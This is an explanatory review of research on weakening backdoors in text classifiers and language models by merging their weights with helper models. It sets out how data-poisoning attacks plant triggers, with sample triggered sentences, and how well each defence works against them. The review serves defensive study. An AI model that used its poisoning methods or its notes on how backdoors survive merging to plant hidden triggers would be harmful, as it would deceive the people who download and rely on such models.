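# Merging models to weaken backdoors: the "Here's a Free Lunch" finding

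## Backdoors, model merging and how a defence is scored

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes a machine-learning model give an output of the attacker's choosing when the input contains a trigger, and act normally otherwise. The trigger may be a word, a sentence, a sentence structure or a pattern of wording. Backdoors are a practical worry because most people download a language model instead of training their own, often from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can post a model without strict checks. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy that needs very little computation. Averaging the weights of a backdoored model (the numbers that training adjusts) with those of a few related models removed most of the backdoor's effect, with little loss of accuracy. How reliable this is depends on which models are averaged, how many there are, and whether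 the attacker anticipated the merge.

### How a classifier acquires a backdoor

Most of the experiments concern text classifiers. Each starts as a general pre-trained model, such as Google's language model BERT, and is then fine-tuned, which means trained further on labelled examples of a single task. SST-2, the most common dataset in this literature, has about 67,000 training sentences from film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative".

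Suppose an attacker wants to be able to make a model label any review negative. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training sentences and labels them all "negative". The trigger predicts the label perfectly in these examples, so the model learns that rule alongside the ordinary task during fine-tuning. Arora and colleagues mostly poisoned 20% of the training data, though they also went down to 1%. An attacker can also leave the data alone and edit the weights of a finished model.

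Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor. In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2. The clean model and one with a rare-word backdoor both reached 92.9% accuracy on normal sentences, but the trigger worked every time in the backdoored model.

The defender has downloaded a model but has no access to its training data and no description of the trigger or the type of attack. That rules out the many defences that search the training set for poisoned examples and then retrain. However, the defender can use other people's models for the same task. Tong and colleagues counted 262 BERT-base models on Hugging Face for SST-2 alone. Any of these can serve as a helper model, which the defender merges with the suspect model to weaken its backdoor. Arora and colleagues require a helper to have the same architecture and the same kind of output as the suspect.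 The helper may carry a backdoor of its own, provided that the pattern is different.

### The five attacks

The 2024 tests used five ways of building a trigger. The table shows what each does to one SST-2 sentence, "it's a scattershot affair, but when it hits its mark it's brilliant".

| Attack | Trigger | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | One, three or five rare words ("cf", "tq", "bb") at random positions | "a scattershot affair tq, but when it hits its mark" |
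| InsertSent | A fixed sentence | The original plus "I watched this movie" |
| Syntactic, also called HiddenKiller | A rare sentence structure: subordinate clause, comma, main clause | "when it hits its mark, it's brilliant" |
| LWS (learnable word substitution) | A learned pattern of synonym swaps | "sediment's a scattershot affair, but when it touches its mark" |
| BITE | Several words that correlate with the target label | "not just another scattershot affair, but maybe even after it misses its mark" |

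A human reader would probably notice a stray "tq". The other attacks use triggers designed to be harder to notice. Syntactic uses a paraphrasing program to rewrite the sentence to fit a template that is very uncommon in the training set. LWS trains a word-swapping component together with a stand-in for the victim model until the swaps reliably activate the backdoor. BITE works in rounds, each time selecting the word that natural-looking edits can associate most strongly with the target label.

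The examples also show that an attack can change a sentence's meaning. The paraphrase has lost the "scattershot affair", and in the BITE version the film now misses its mark. A classifier with no backdoor might label the BITE version negative, which is the label the attacker wants.

### ASR, clean accuracy and the benign floor

Two numbers, attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, describe a backdoored classifier. *BITE* (2022), which introduced the attack of that name, defines ASR as the percentage of test inputs whose true label is not the target label that the model assigns to the target once the trigger is added. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger.

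A defence needs to be scored on both attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, because it can remove a backdoor by ruining the model. Tong and colleagues ran a defence called PURE, which prunes parts of the network and then fine-tunes it, on RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT. ASR on SST-2 fell to 0%, but clean accuracy fell to 50.9%, which is about the same as random guessing on a two-label task.

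A high ASR can mislead, as a low one can. A model that never had a backdoor still misclassifies some triggered inputs, and every error towards the target label counts as a successful attack. The ASR of such a model is the benign floor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* by training BERT on clean SST-2 data and testing it on triggered sentences. The ASR was 8.92% with BadNet's rare words, 25.46% with Syntactic paraphrases, and 79.45% with an attack that rewrites sentences in the style of poetry. For the poetry attack, the ASR of a backdoored model was 93.35%.

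They found two causes besides plain error. Paraphrasing produces odd sentences unlike anything in the training data, and it sometimes changes the meaning, so the "wrong" label is right. They suggested subtracting the clean model's ASR from the backdoored model's. On that measure the poetry attack scores about 14 points and the Syntactic attack about 73, although their raw scores are close.

Arora and colleagues report the floor for every combination of attack and dataset they test. OLID contains offensive and inoffensive tweets, AG News contains news items on four topics, and QNLI contains questions paired with sentences that may or may not answer them.

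| Benign floor, BERT (ASR in %) | BadNet | InsertSent | Syntactic | LWS | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 |
| OLID | 33.3 | 39.3 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 30.7 |
| AG News | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| QNLI | 11.3 | 11.7 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 35.2 |

What an ASR of 20% means depends on the dataset and the attack. For Syntactic on SST-2, it is about three points above a clean model's score, so the backdoor is practically gone. On AG News, it would mean that a good part of the backdoor still works. On OLID, it would be below a clean model's score for every attack in the table. In the 2024 paper, merging lowered the ASR for Syntactic on SST-2 from 95.7% to 19.2%, removing all but two or three of the 79 points that the backdoor had added to a clean model's score.

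The floor is only an approximate lower bound, and it varies by model. For BadNet on SST-2, Tong and colleagues measured 8.5% with BERT and 4.1% with RoBERTa-large. They also left BITE out of their main results because its trigger words are already associated with the target label in ordinary language, so even a clean model is affected by them. Any BITE figure on SST-2 should therefore be compared with a floor of about 40%.

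The problem mostly goes away when the attacker wants the model to generate specific text instead of a label, since a clean model hardly ever produces that text by accident. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the clean models had an ASR of 0.0% in every test, at every size and training stage.

### Merging homologous models

Merging combines the weights of several models, position by position, into one model. This fails badly for two arbitrary networks, because networks that started from different random weights can solve the same task in incompatible ways, and their average may not solve it at all. Merging tends to work for homologous models, which have the same architecture and come from the same pre-trained base. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) explain in *TIES-Merging* that such models share part of their training path and can often be combined without first realigning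 their neurons.

The simplest rule is weight averaging, which Arora and colleagues abbreviate to WAG. If W_p stands for the weights of the suspect model and W_1 to W_(n−1) for those of the helpers, the merged weights are

W′ = (1/n) (W_p + Σ W_k), with the sum running over k = 1, …, n−1.

The suspect model contributes half of the result when it is merged with one helper, and a sixth when it is merged with five. The rule needs no data, no further training and no decision about which model to trust.

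The other merging methods are easier to describe using task vectors. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of its pre-trained base, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. It contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including the backdoor if the model was poisoned. If all n models share the base W_0, the averaging formula becomes W′ = W_0 + (1/n)(τ_p + Σ τ_k). Averaging therefore keeps the base intact and scales each model's changes by 1/n.

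*Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (Matena and Raffel, 2021) describes **Fisher merging**, which averages models using shares set separately for each parameter. A model counts for more where its Fisher information is high, meaning that a small change to the parameter would alter the model's predictions a lot. Estimating Fisher information requires gradients on examples from the model's training data, so the method is hard to use for a defender who has none of that data.

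**TIES**, from Yadav and colleagues, first sets the small entries of each task vector to zero, keeping the largest 20% in the standard recipe. For each weight, it then picks the sign, plus or minus, with the larger total change across the models, and averages only the entries with that sign. This average excludes zeros, so a large change that only the suspect model made can keep its full size, whereas WAG would divide it by n.

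*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DARE, which prepares models for merging and leaves the merging itself to another rule, such as TIES. DARE deletes a random share p of the entries in each task vector and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p), which keeps the expected change the same. In the paper, the models' internal representations kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original ones even with 90% of the entries deleted.

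### Where the idea came from

Model averaging became popular as a way to improve accuracy. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the versions' weights instead. Their best-known averaged model scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, compared with 90.78% for the best single model, and took no more compute to run than one model.

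"Model soups" describes a plain recipe, which averages the weights of all the models, and a "greedy" one, which adds a model only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. The greedy recipe usually produced the more accurate merged model. But it would not protect against a backdoor, because a backdoored model with good accuracy on clean data passes the same test.

Arora and colleagues write that they are "the first to propose using model merging to sanitize backdoored models". Whether that is right depends on the definition of "merging", because at least two groups, neither of which they cite, had already repaired backdoored models by combining weights.

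The closer precedent is Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*. Their defender has a backdoored BERT classifier, the clean pre-trained BERT from the official source, and a small set of clean labelled examples, often only 64. The method keeps a random selection of the backdoored weights and resets the others to their pre-trained values:

w_mix = m ⊙ w_backdoored + (1 − m) ⊙ w_pre-trained,

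where m is a string of zeros and ones and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Fine-tuning on the clean examples follows. An additional step resets the embeddings (the numerical representations) of the 200 most suspicious words, in case the attacker hid the backdoor there. On SST-2 the complete procedure lowered the average ASR from 100% to 16.6%, and clean accuracy from 91.7% to 89.5%. Harder tasks gave it more trouble: with 64 examples, one sentence-trigger attack on QNLI still had an ASR of 86%.

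In an older case from image recognition, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, took two backdoored networks and used a little clean data to train a curve through weight space from one to the other. Each point on the curve is a weighted sum of the two networks and a third set of weights learned in training. One tenth of the way along, the shares are 81% for the first network, 18% for the learned weights and 1% for the second network. When the curve was trained on 2,500 clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the model at that point had 88% clean accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.1%.

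The 2024 claim is too broad if it means that nobody had combined weights to remove a backdoor, but it seems fair if it refers only to merging a suspect model with other fine-tuned models, using no clean data and no training afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues tried their mixing step alone, keeping about 30% of the backdoored weights, it removed the backdoor but clean accuracy dropped sharply, and only fine-tuning restored it. They were mixing in pre-trained weights, which had not been trained on the task. Models already fine-tuned on the task can dilute the suspect's weights without removing its ability to do the task, which is why the 2024 method could skip the final fine-tuning.

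## The 2024 experiments on backdoored text models

Arora and colleagues ran most of their tests on BERT-base, which they fine-tuned separately on SST-2, OLID, AG News and QNLI. For each dataset they trained one benign model and five backdoored ones, one per attack, and poisoned 20% of the training data for each backdoored model. They trained all the models for three epochs (passes through the training data) with the same settings. The main figures are averages over three runs, and the standard deviation of the attack success rate (ASR) was at most 1.5 points.

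The main results come from merging all six models. For example, when the BadNet model is the suspect, it is merged with the benign model and the four models with other backdoors. The five backdoors have different triggers, but within each dataset they share a target label: "negative" on SST-2, "not offensive" on OLID, "sports" on AG News and "entailment" on QNLI. The fall in ASR therefore can't come from the other backdoors shifting an input towards a different label.

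This set-up is hard for merging in one respect, because four of the five helpers carry backdoors themselves. It is otherwise fairly easy, because the helpers were trained on the same dataset as the suspect for the same number of epochs, and no two of them share a trigger. Someone who picks helpers from Hugging Face can't assume that any of these conditions hold.

### The effect of adding models

On SST-2, Arora and colleagues also tried smaller merges.

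| ASR on SST-2 (%) | Backdoored model alone | With one benign helper | Five backdoored models merged | All six merged | Benign floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| Average | 95.0 | 51.3 | 25.5 | 23.1 | 18.4 |

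When a backdoored model is merged with one benign model, the BadNet trigger still works on 59.3% of inputs and the LWS trigger on 66.1%. On average, merging with one benign model removes 57% of the backdoors' increase in attack success over the benign baseline, while the six-model merge removes 94%.

Merging the five backdoored models without a benign one gave an average ASR of 25.5%, half the figure for merging one backdoored model with one benign model. This comparison only covers models with different triggers. Adding the benign model lowered the ASR slightly further, mainly against BadNet and LWS. Arora and colleagues attribute the trend to the backdoor becoming a minority among the merged models.

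The paper has no results for merges of three or four models trained on SST-2, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the first one or two extra helpers. This matters to a defender who can find only one suitable helper, a case that Tong and colleagues later studied.

### Results on the four datasets

The next table shows each dataset's results, averaged over the five attacks, before and after the six-model merge. The last row and the "excess removed" column are calculated from the published averages. The excess is the part of the ASR above the benign floor.

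| Dataset | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Benign floor (%) | Excess removed | Clean accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 94% | 92.4 → 92.9 |
| OLID | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 | 85% | 83.5 → 84.5 |
| AG News | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 99% | 94.4 → 94.5 |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 | 87% | 89.5 → 88.9 |
| Mean | 95.4 | 25.7 | 19.6 | 92% | 90.0 → 90.2 |

Merging lowered the mean attack success rate by about 70 points, or 73% (about 75% in the paper's abstract). The percentage drop understates the effect, because merging removed about 92% of the excess over the benign baseline.

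Most of the 50.5% attack success rate on OLID is ordinary misclassification. More of the backdoor's effect remains on QNLI, where the average rate is 11 points above the floor. Much of that gap comes from two attacks. LWS stayed at 31.5% against a floor of 14.0%, and InsertSent at 28.9% against 11.7%. InsertSent was also 16 points above its floor on OLID. In these cases, a noticeable part of the backdoor survived even with five helper models.

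The "free lunch" in the title refers to clean accuracy, which merging largely preserved. Accuracy rose slightly on three datasets and fell by 0.6 points on QNLI. The largest loss for any single attack was 1.1 points.

### Comparison with four other defences

Arora and colleagues compared merging with four existing defences, two of which work on the training data:

- **ABL** (anti-backdoor learning) starts from a set of suspected poisoned examples and trains the model to unlearn them.
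- **Z-Defense**, an earlier method by two of the same authors, looks for phrases that correlate suspiciously well with a label and deletes the training examples that contain them.
- **ONION** uses a separate language model, GPT-2-large, to find and remove words that look out of place in an input.
- **DAN** uses a set of clean examples to identify triggered inputs by their unusual internal representations.

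| Defence | SST-2 ASR (%) | OLID ASR (%) | AG News ASR (%) | QNLI ASR (%) | Mean clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 54.5 | 96.4 | 51.1 | 39.2 | 89.5 |
| Z-Defense | 39.6 | 57.1 | 40.8 | 35.5 | 90.1 |
| ONION | 81.5 | 88.8 | 57.7 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| DAN | 29.4 | 27.2 | 19.2 | 3.2 | 88.6 |
| Merging six models | 23.1 | 50.5 | 2.8 | 26.5 | 90.2 |

The abstract's claim that merging "consistently outperforms" the other methods is too strong, because DAN has a lower mean ASR across the four datasets (19.8%, compared with 25.7% for merging). The paper describes merging as "closely trailing" DAN on OLID and QNLI, but the gap is 23 percentage points on each. Merging had the lowest ASR in five of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset.

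Merging's main advantage is that it never failed badly. The merged model's ASR was always within 18 points of the benign floor, whereas each of the other defences barely weakened some backdoors. ABL left BadNet's ASR at 100% on OLID. Z-Defense left LWS at 94% or more on every dataset, probably because LWS swaps in synonyms and so leaves no telltale phrase to find. DAN left BITE at 79.9% on SST-2 and 74.9% on AG News. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has good reason to prefer merging.

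The comparison with DAN is also slightly uneven because DAN filters inputs, so it can reject a triggered sentence that even a clean model would misclassify. This is how it reached an ASR of 0% for Syntactic on OLID, where the benign model's ASR was 58.3%. A merged model must label every input, so the lowest ASR it can reach is roughly the benign model's.

Arora and colleagues object that DAN requires the exact number of clean and poisoned inputs in advance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), who introduced DAN in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, require only a small set of clean validation examples. DAN records how each layer of the network represents these examples, then measures how far a new input lies from them in each layer. It rejects the input if the largest of these distances exceeds a threshold. Chen, Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that DAN would reject 5% of clean validation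 inputs, which doesn't require knowing the number of poisoned ones. Against six attacks on SST-2, DAN let through an average of 0.5% of successful triggered inputs. The requirement Arora and colleagues describe may therefore come from how they ran DAN. DAN still needs clean examples, which merging doesn't require.

### Other merging rules, poisoning rates and models

The choice of merging rule made little difference. On SST-2, the average ASR was 23.1% with plain weight averaging (WAG), 23.5% with Fisher merging and 22.8% with TIES. TIES was also slightly better than WAG on OLID and QNLI, while Fisher merging was slightly worse on all four datasets. TIES risks keeping the suspect model's large changes at full size, but this caused no visible harm with five helpers. But when the helpers came from other datasets, TIES left a higher ASR than WAG, so Arora and colleagues made WAG their main method.

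Arora and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates. With only 1% of SST-2 poisoned, BadNet still had an ASR of 99.7% before merging. Merging reduced it to 13.3%, close to the 12.7% obtained at the 20% rate. The rate mattered more on QNLI, where the ASR for LWS after merging was between 17% and 19% at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but 31.5% at 20%. BadNet's ASR rose similarly, from 13.6% at the 10% rate to 21.3% at the 20% rate. They conclude that the method does not depend on the poisoning rate, which their SST-2 results support better than their QNLI results do.

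The larger models RoBERTa-large, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B gave similar or better results. Arora and colleagues trained the last two, which have 7 billion parameters each, with LoRA, which saves computation by freezing the original weights and training small additional matrices. The average ASR after merging on SST-2 was 19.1% for RoBERTa-large and 17.0% for both Llama2 and Mistral, compared with 23.1% for BERT. On QNLI it was 14.3% for RoBERTa-large, 19.0% for Llama2 and 13.4% for Mistral, compared with 26.5% for BERT. Arora and colleagues give no benign floors for the larger models, so it is hard to tell whether the backdoors became weaker or the models made fewer mistakes.

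Arora and colleagues also tested merging against RIPPLEs, an attack that builds a backdoor into a model's weights before the user fine-tunes it and is designed to survive that fine-tuning. They poisoned BERT with it, using reviews from Amazon, IMDB or Yelp, and then fine-tuned the model on clean SST-2 data. Clean fine-tuning data gives no protection here, but they report that merging with the backdoored models from the main experiment neutralised the attack. However, the test again relied on several other models trained for SST-2.

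### Helpers trained on other data

To simulate a defender who can't match the suspect model's training data, Arora and colleagues trained three clean sentiment classifiers on reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, and merged them with each backdoored SST-2 model.

| Helpers | BadNet ASR (%) | InsertSent ASR (%) | Syntactic ASR (%) | LWS ASR (%) | BITE ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5 | 99.4 | 83.9 | 89.9 | 64.3 |
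| Yelp | 84.8 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 82.3 | 57.6 |
| Amazon | 78.0 | 23.9 | 55.6 | 68.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8 | 30.5 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 50.5 |
| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8 | 10.5 | 37.6 | 49.0 | 45.6 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3 | 6.2 | 35.6 | 44.7 | 45.9 |
| All three | 13.1 | 5.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 42.9 |

Merging the suspect model with the IMDB model alone had almost no effect on BadNet and InsertSent, although the IMDB model supplied half of the merged weights. Halving the suspect model's share is therefore not enough to weaken a backdoor. However, adding the IMDB model to the Yelp and Amazon models lowered the BadNet ASR from 22.3% to 13.1%, so a model that is ineffective alone can still help when combined with others. Using all three gave an average ASR of 25.6%, close to the 23.1% of the six-model merge, and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

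Arora and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, using eight BERT-base sentiment models from Hugging Face without detailed information about how they were trained. Judging by their names, at least three were trained on tweets and one on poems. The researchers merged a backdoored SST-2 model with each of the 28 possible pairs of these models. Merging lowered the ASR substantially, and for BITE brought it close to the benign floor, though BITE is the least demanding case because its floor is so high.

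### Language models that follow instructions

Arora and colleagues also merged backdoored instruction-tuned models, which are trained to carry out written requests, with a single benign model. One of the backdoored models came from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), which describes an attack on models built from Google's T5. The trigger is a phrase such as "James Bond", and the attack succeeds when the model classifies a negative text containing it as positive. Merging lowered the ASR from 92% to 18%, against a floor of 15%.

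The strongest single-helper result involved models from a 2023 competition in which teams tried to recover hidden triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe these models as versions of the Pythia language model with 1,000 backdoors each, made up of ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Arora and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the output contained the target text. Merging lowered the ASR from 98.5% to 2.0%, compared with 0% for the benign model. Changing how the model chose its words did not change the merged model's ASR.

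These backdoors had damaged the model's general abilities, and merging repaired part of the damage.

| Benchmark score | Benign | Backdoored | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 56.4 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 72.5 | 67.4 | 70.4 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 61.8 | 50.0 | 55.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 57.0 | 45.3 | 53.0 |

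On average, the merged model regained a little over half of the lost points. The benign model was still better on every benchmark, so someone who already has a trustworthy model for the same purpose would be wiser to use it directly.

Arora and colleagues don't discuss why one helper worked so well here but left BadNet at 59.3% on SST-2. For the Pythia models, part of the reason may be that the attack succeeds only if the model reproduces a whole text. One wrong word breaks the match, so weakening the backdoor modestly could lower ASR a lot. That can't explain the "James Bond" result, where the attacker only needs a wrong label.

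A final instruction-tuned model had a backdoor that made it mention McDonald's. Merging lowered the share of answers that did so from 3.4% to 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for the benign model. The attack was so weak before merging that the result adds little evidence.

### Does training length matter?

In the SST-2 experiments described so far, the suspect model and its same-dataset helpers had trained for the same number of epochs. Arora and colleagues also trained benign and backdoored models for three, six and nine epochs and merged them in pairs. Merging worked less well when the backdoored model had trained longer than the benign one. The worst combination, a nine-epoch backdoored model and a three-epoch benign one, had an ASR of 67.3% after merging.

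They then returned to six-model merges. Each of the six models could have one of three training lengths, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and they tested 200 of these at random. The ASR varied somewhat but stayed far below that of the undefended models, and they concluded that the method's effectiveness is "independent of the training footsteps".

That conclusion doesn't follow, because random sampling mixes long-trained and short-trained helpers and so mostly tests average cases. For any given attack, only one of the 729 combinations merges a nine-epoch suspect with five three-epoch helpers, and a sample of 200 has about a 27% chance of including it. The attacker decides how long to train the backdoored model, and the defender may not know how long that was. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that training length usually matters little with five helpers of mixed training lengths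 but can matter a great deal with one helper.

### The limitations they state

Arora and colleagues list four limitations. Two are that a helper must have the same architecture as the suspect and produce the same kind of output, which can make suitable helpers hard to find. Most of the tests used poisoned training data, and attacks that alter the weights directly need more study.

The remaining limitation is that "Here's a Free Lunch" has no theory to predict how many helpers a given attack requires, or whether some models make especially good "antidotes". Its results suggest that some do. Against InsertSent, a single helper trained on Amazon reviews left an ASR of 23.9%, while one trained on IMDB reviews left 99.4%.

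## Later tests with fewer helpers or shared backdoors

The 2024 experiments left open how well averaging works when a defender finds only one helper, and what happens when several of the merged models carry the same backdoor. Three later papers, each proposing its own method, are relevant to these questions.

Two of the three later tests are not fully independent of the original. The paper by Tong and colleagues shares two authors with the 2024 paper, and *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) shares four of its five authors with it. Both groups were presenting a replacement for averaging, so they had a reason to make it look weak, but they also knew well how to run it.

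### One helper trained on other data

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on poisoned data and merged each backdoored model with one clean helper trained on a related dataset, which for SST-2 was IMDB film reviews. After averaging, the ASR was 84.4% for BadNet, 60.1% for InsertSent, 58.8% for LWS and 56.2% for Syntactic. With TIES, it ranged from 88.8% to 100%.

The next table gives averages over these four attacks, calculated from the published figures. GMS is Tong and colleagues' own method, explained below. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

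| Dataset (helper's data) | WAG ASR (%) | TIES ASR (%) | GMS ASR (%) | Benign floor (%) | Clean accuracy, suspect → GMS (%) | Clean accuracy, helper alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (IMDB) | 64.9 | 95.6 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 95.9 → 91.8 | 89.1 |
| OLID (abusive tweets) | 58.0 | 49.3 | 44.1 | 39.8 | 85.1 → 84.6 | 84.4 |
| MNLI (SNLI) | 72.4 | 88.9 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 89.5 → 86.4 | 84.1 |
| AG News (BBC News) | 89.9 | 99.3 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 95.0 → 91.4 | 70.2 |

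The weak result for averaging agrees with the 2024 paper, where an IMDB helper alone did almost nothing for BERT. Tong and colleagues repeated that test and got better results for averaging, with 74.3% for BadNet where Arora and colleagues had found 99.5%, so there is no sign that they handicapped it. The gap shows how much the outcome can vary between two helpers trained on the same kind of review.

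### Does the merging rule matter after all?

The choice of merging rule seemed to matter much more with one IMDB helper, where plain averaging and TIES ended about 31 points apart, than with five helpers, where they ended 0.3 points apart on SST-2. Tong and colleagues suggest that merging rules are built to preserve whatever each model has learned and cannot distinguish a backdoor from a legitimate task.

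That explains why backdoors survive a merge, but not why the two rules give different results, since it applies to both. The gap more likely arises because TIES can keep the suspect model's large changes at full size, while WAG halves them.

Similarly, TIES left a higher average ASR than WAG in all 30 of Li and colleagues' two-model merges of text classifiers. OLID in the table above is an exception, where TIES did better against all four attacks. The 2024 finding therefore seems to hold for large merges of models trained on the same data, but WAG is usually the safer choice for merging two models.

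### Guided module substitution

Tong and colleagues' alternative, guided module substitution (GMS), replaces whole parts of the suspect model with the helper's. The parts are the six main weight matrices in each layer: four in the attention block, which relates words to one another, and two in the feed-forward block that follows. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and so 144 such matrices, which gives 2¹⁴⁴ possible combinations. GMS searches a small fraction of them:

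1. It draws a random sample of the suspect's training data to serve as a "clean" set, even though some of the examples may be poisoned.
2. It collects the training examples that the suspect classifies most confidently and treats them as poisoned, because backdoored models tend to be unusually sure about triggered inputs.
3. It replaces all six matrices in every layer with the helper's.
4. It then tries giving parts back to the suspect, either one type of matrix across all the replaced layers or all the replaced matrices in one layer. Each option gets a score, which rises with the fall in ASR on the "poisoned" set and drops with any loss of accuracy on the "clean" set. GMS makes the change with the best score.
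5. It repeats step 4 until the score stops improving, and returns the best model it found.

On SST-2 this left an ASR of 1.9% to 10.4%, roughly that of a clean model, and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. The IMDB helper alone had an average ASR of 9.1% and was under three points less accurate than the GMS model, so a defender who trusted the helper could have used it without merging. The case for GMS is much stronger on AG News, where the helper alone was 21 points less accurate.

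GMS is also useful when the defender doesn't trust the helper. Tong and colleagues purified a BadNet model with a helper that was trained on SST-2 and had a Syntactic backdoor. The ASR fell from 100% to 4.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%. This backdoored helper, which had the right training data, reduced accuracy less than a clean helper trained on IMDB did.

GMS failed when the helper had the same trigger as the suspect, and the ASR stayed at 100%. GMS can only choose between the suspect's parts and the helper's, and both models had learned the same backdoor. With an IMDB helper that had different BadNet trigger words, the ASR was only 6.8%.

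The larger drawback is that GMS, unlike the 2024 method, assumes the defender trained the model on untrusted data and still has at least a small part of that data, such as 1%. Tong and colleagues also tried using a wholly clean dataset instead. The ASR was 4.7%, but accuracy was 88.3%, about the same as the IMDB helper's, so the search may have done little more than switch to the helper. Reusing a list of replacements is more promising. Without a new search, the list found for BadNet on SST-2 left ASRs of 9.8% to 22.3% for the other three attacks.

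### Module switching between two models

Li and colleagues merged pairs of RoBERTa-large models trained on the same dataset, which separates the effect of having one helper from the effect of mismatched data. On SST-2, averaging with a benign model left an average ASR of 28.3% over the four attacks, compared with 64.9% when Tong and colleagues used the IMDB helper. The undefended models have the same ASRs in both papers, so they are probably the same models. Using a helper trained on the suspect's own dataset therefore removes about two thirds of the excess over the benign floor in Tong and colleagues' SST-2 test.

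Li and colleagues' own method, module switching, also fills each of the 144 positions with a complete matrix from one model or the other, but the choice is made differently than in GMS. The method is based on the idea that a backdoor works as a shortcut through several connected modules, and that two models rarely have their shortcuts in the same place. Alternating between the models should therefore break both shortcuts. They support this argument with a theorem about two-layer networks.

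The search for a good arrangement uses neither the models' weights nor any data. It scores each arrangement, with a penalty whenever two connected modules come from the same model. The connection can be within a layer, between neighbouring layers, or along the "residual" paths that carry information past several layers, where the penalty halves with each layer of distance. The score also penalises uneven use of the two models and rewards variety between layers. An evolutionary algorithm starts from random arrangements, and in each of two million rounds it alters them at random and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The resulting arrangement works for any pair of models with the same structure.

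One arrangement gives two candidates, depending on which model takes which role. To choose between them, the method constructs artificial inputs that push the models towards each label. It flags the label whose artificial inputs have internal representations least similar to those of clean examples. It then picks the candidate whose representations of clean inputs are least similar to those of the flagged label's artificial inputs.

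| Models merged (SST-2) | WAG ASR (%) | TIES ASR (%) | Module switching ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet + InsertSent | 31.9 | 52.9 | 22.0 |
| BadNet + LWS | 62.2 | 77.1 | 40.4 |
| BadNet + Syntactic | 46.4 | 63.6 | 34.1 |
| InsertSent + LWS | 29.2 | 50.3 | 25.8 |
| InsertSent + Syntactic | 20.5 | 38.3 | 19.4 |
| LWS + Syntactic | 51.1 | 66.8 | 52.9 |
| Benign + BadNet | 39.3 | 69.2 | 12.2 |
| Benign + InsertSent | 5.5 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
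| Benign + LWS | 43.3 | 60.7 | 39.0 |
| Benign + Syntactic | 24.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 |

Rows with two backdoors show the average of the two ASRs. Switching kept clean accuracy at about 96%, avoiding the loss that GMS caused with its IMDB helper. Its clearest gains were against BadNet. Across SST-2, MNLI and AG News, switching did worse than averaging in six of the 30 pairs, five of which involved Syntactic. The largest gap was on AG News, where the ASR after merging a Syntactic model with a benign one was 48.0% with switching and 36.4% with averaging.

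Much of the improvement comes from choosing the right candidate. For the six pairs of backdoored SST-2 models, the chosen candidates had an average ASR of 32.4% and the rejected ones 41.9%, compared with 40.2% for WAG. Picking at random would give about 37%, three points better than WAG. Choosing also requires clean data, which WAG doesn't need.

One helper was often enough to weaken backdoors in image models. Li and colleagues merged backdoored vision transformers, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a benign one. Averaging the models reduced the attack success rate to between 10% and 19% for all four attacks, compared with floors of 8% to 10%. Merging was less effective for some pairs of backdoored image models, leaving an average success rate of 39.5% in the worst case.

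### Adding a third model

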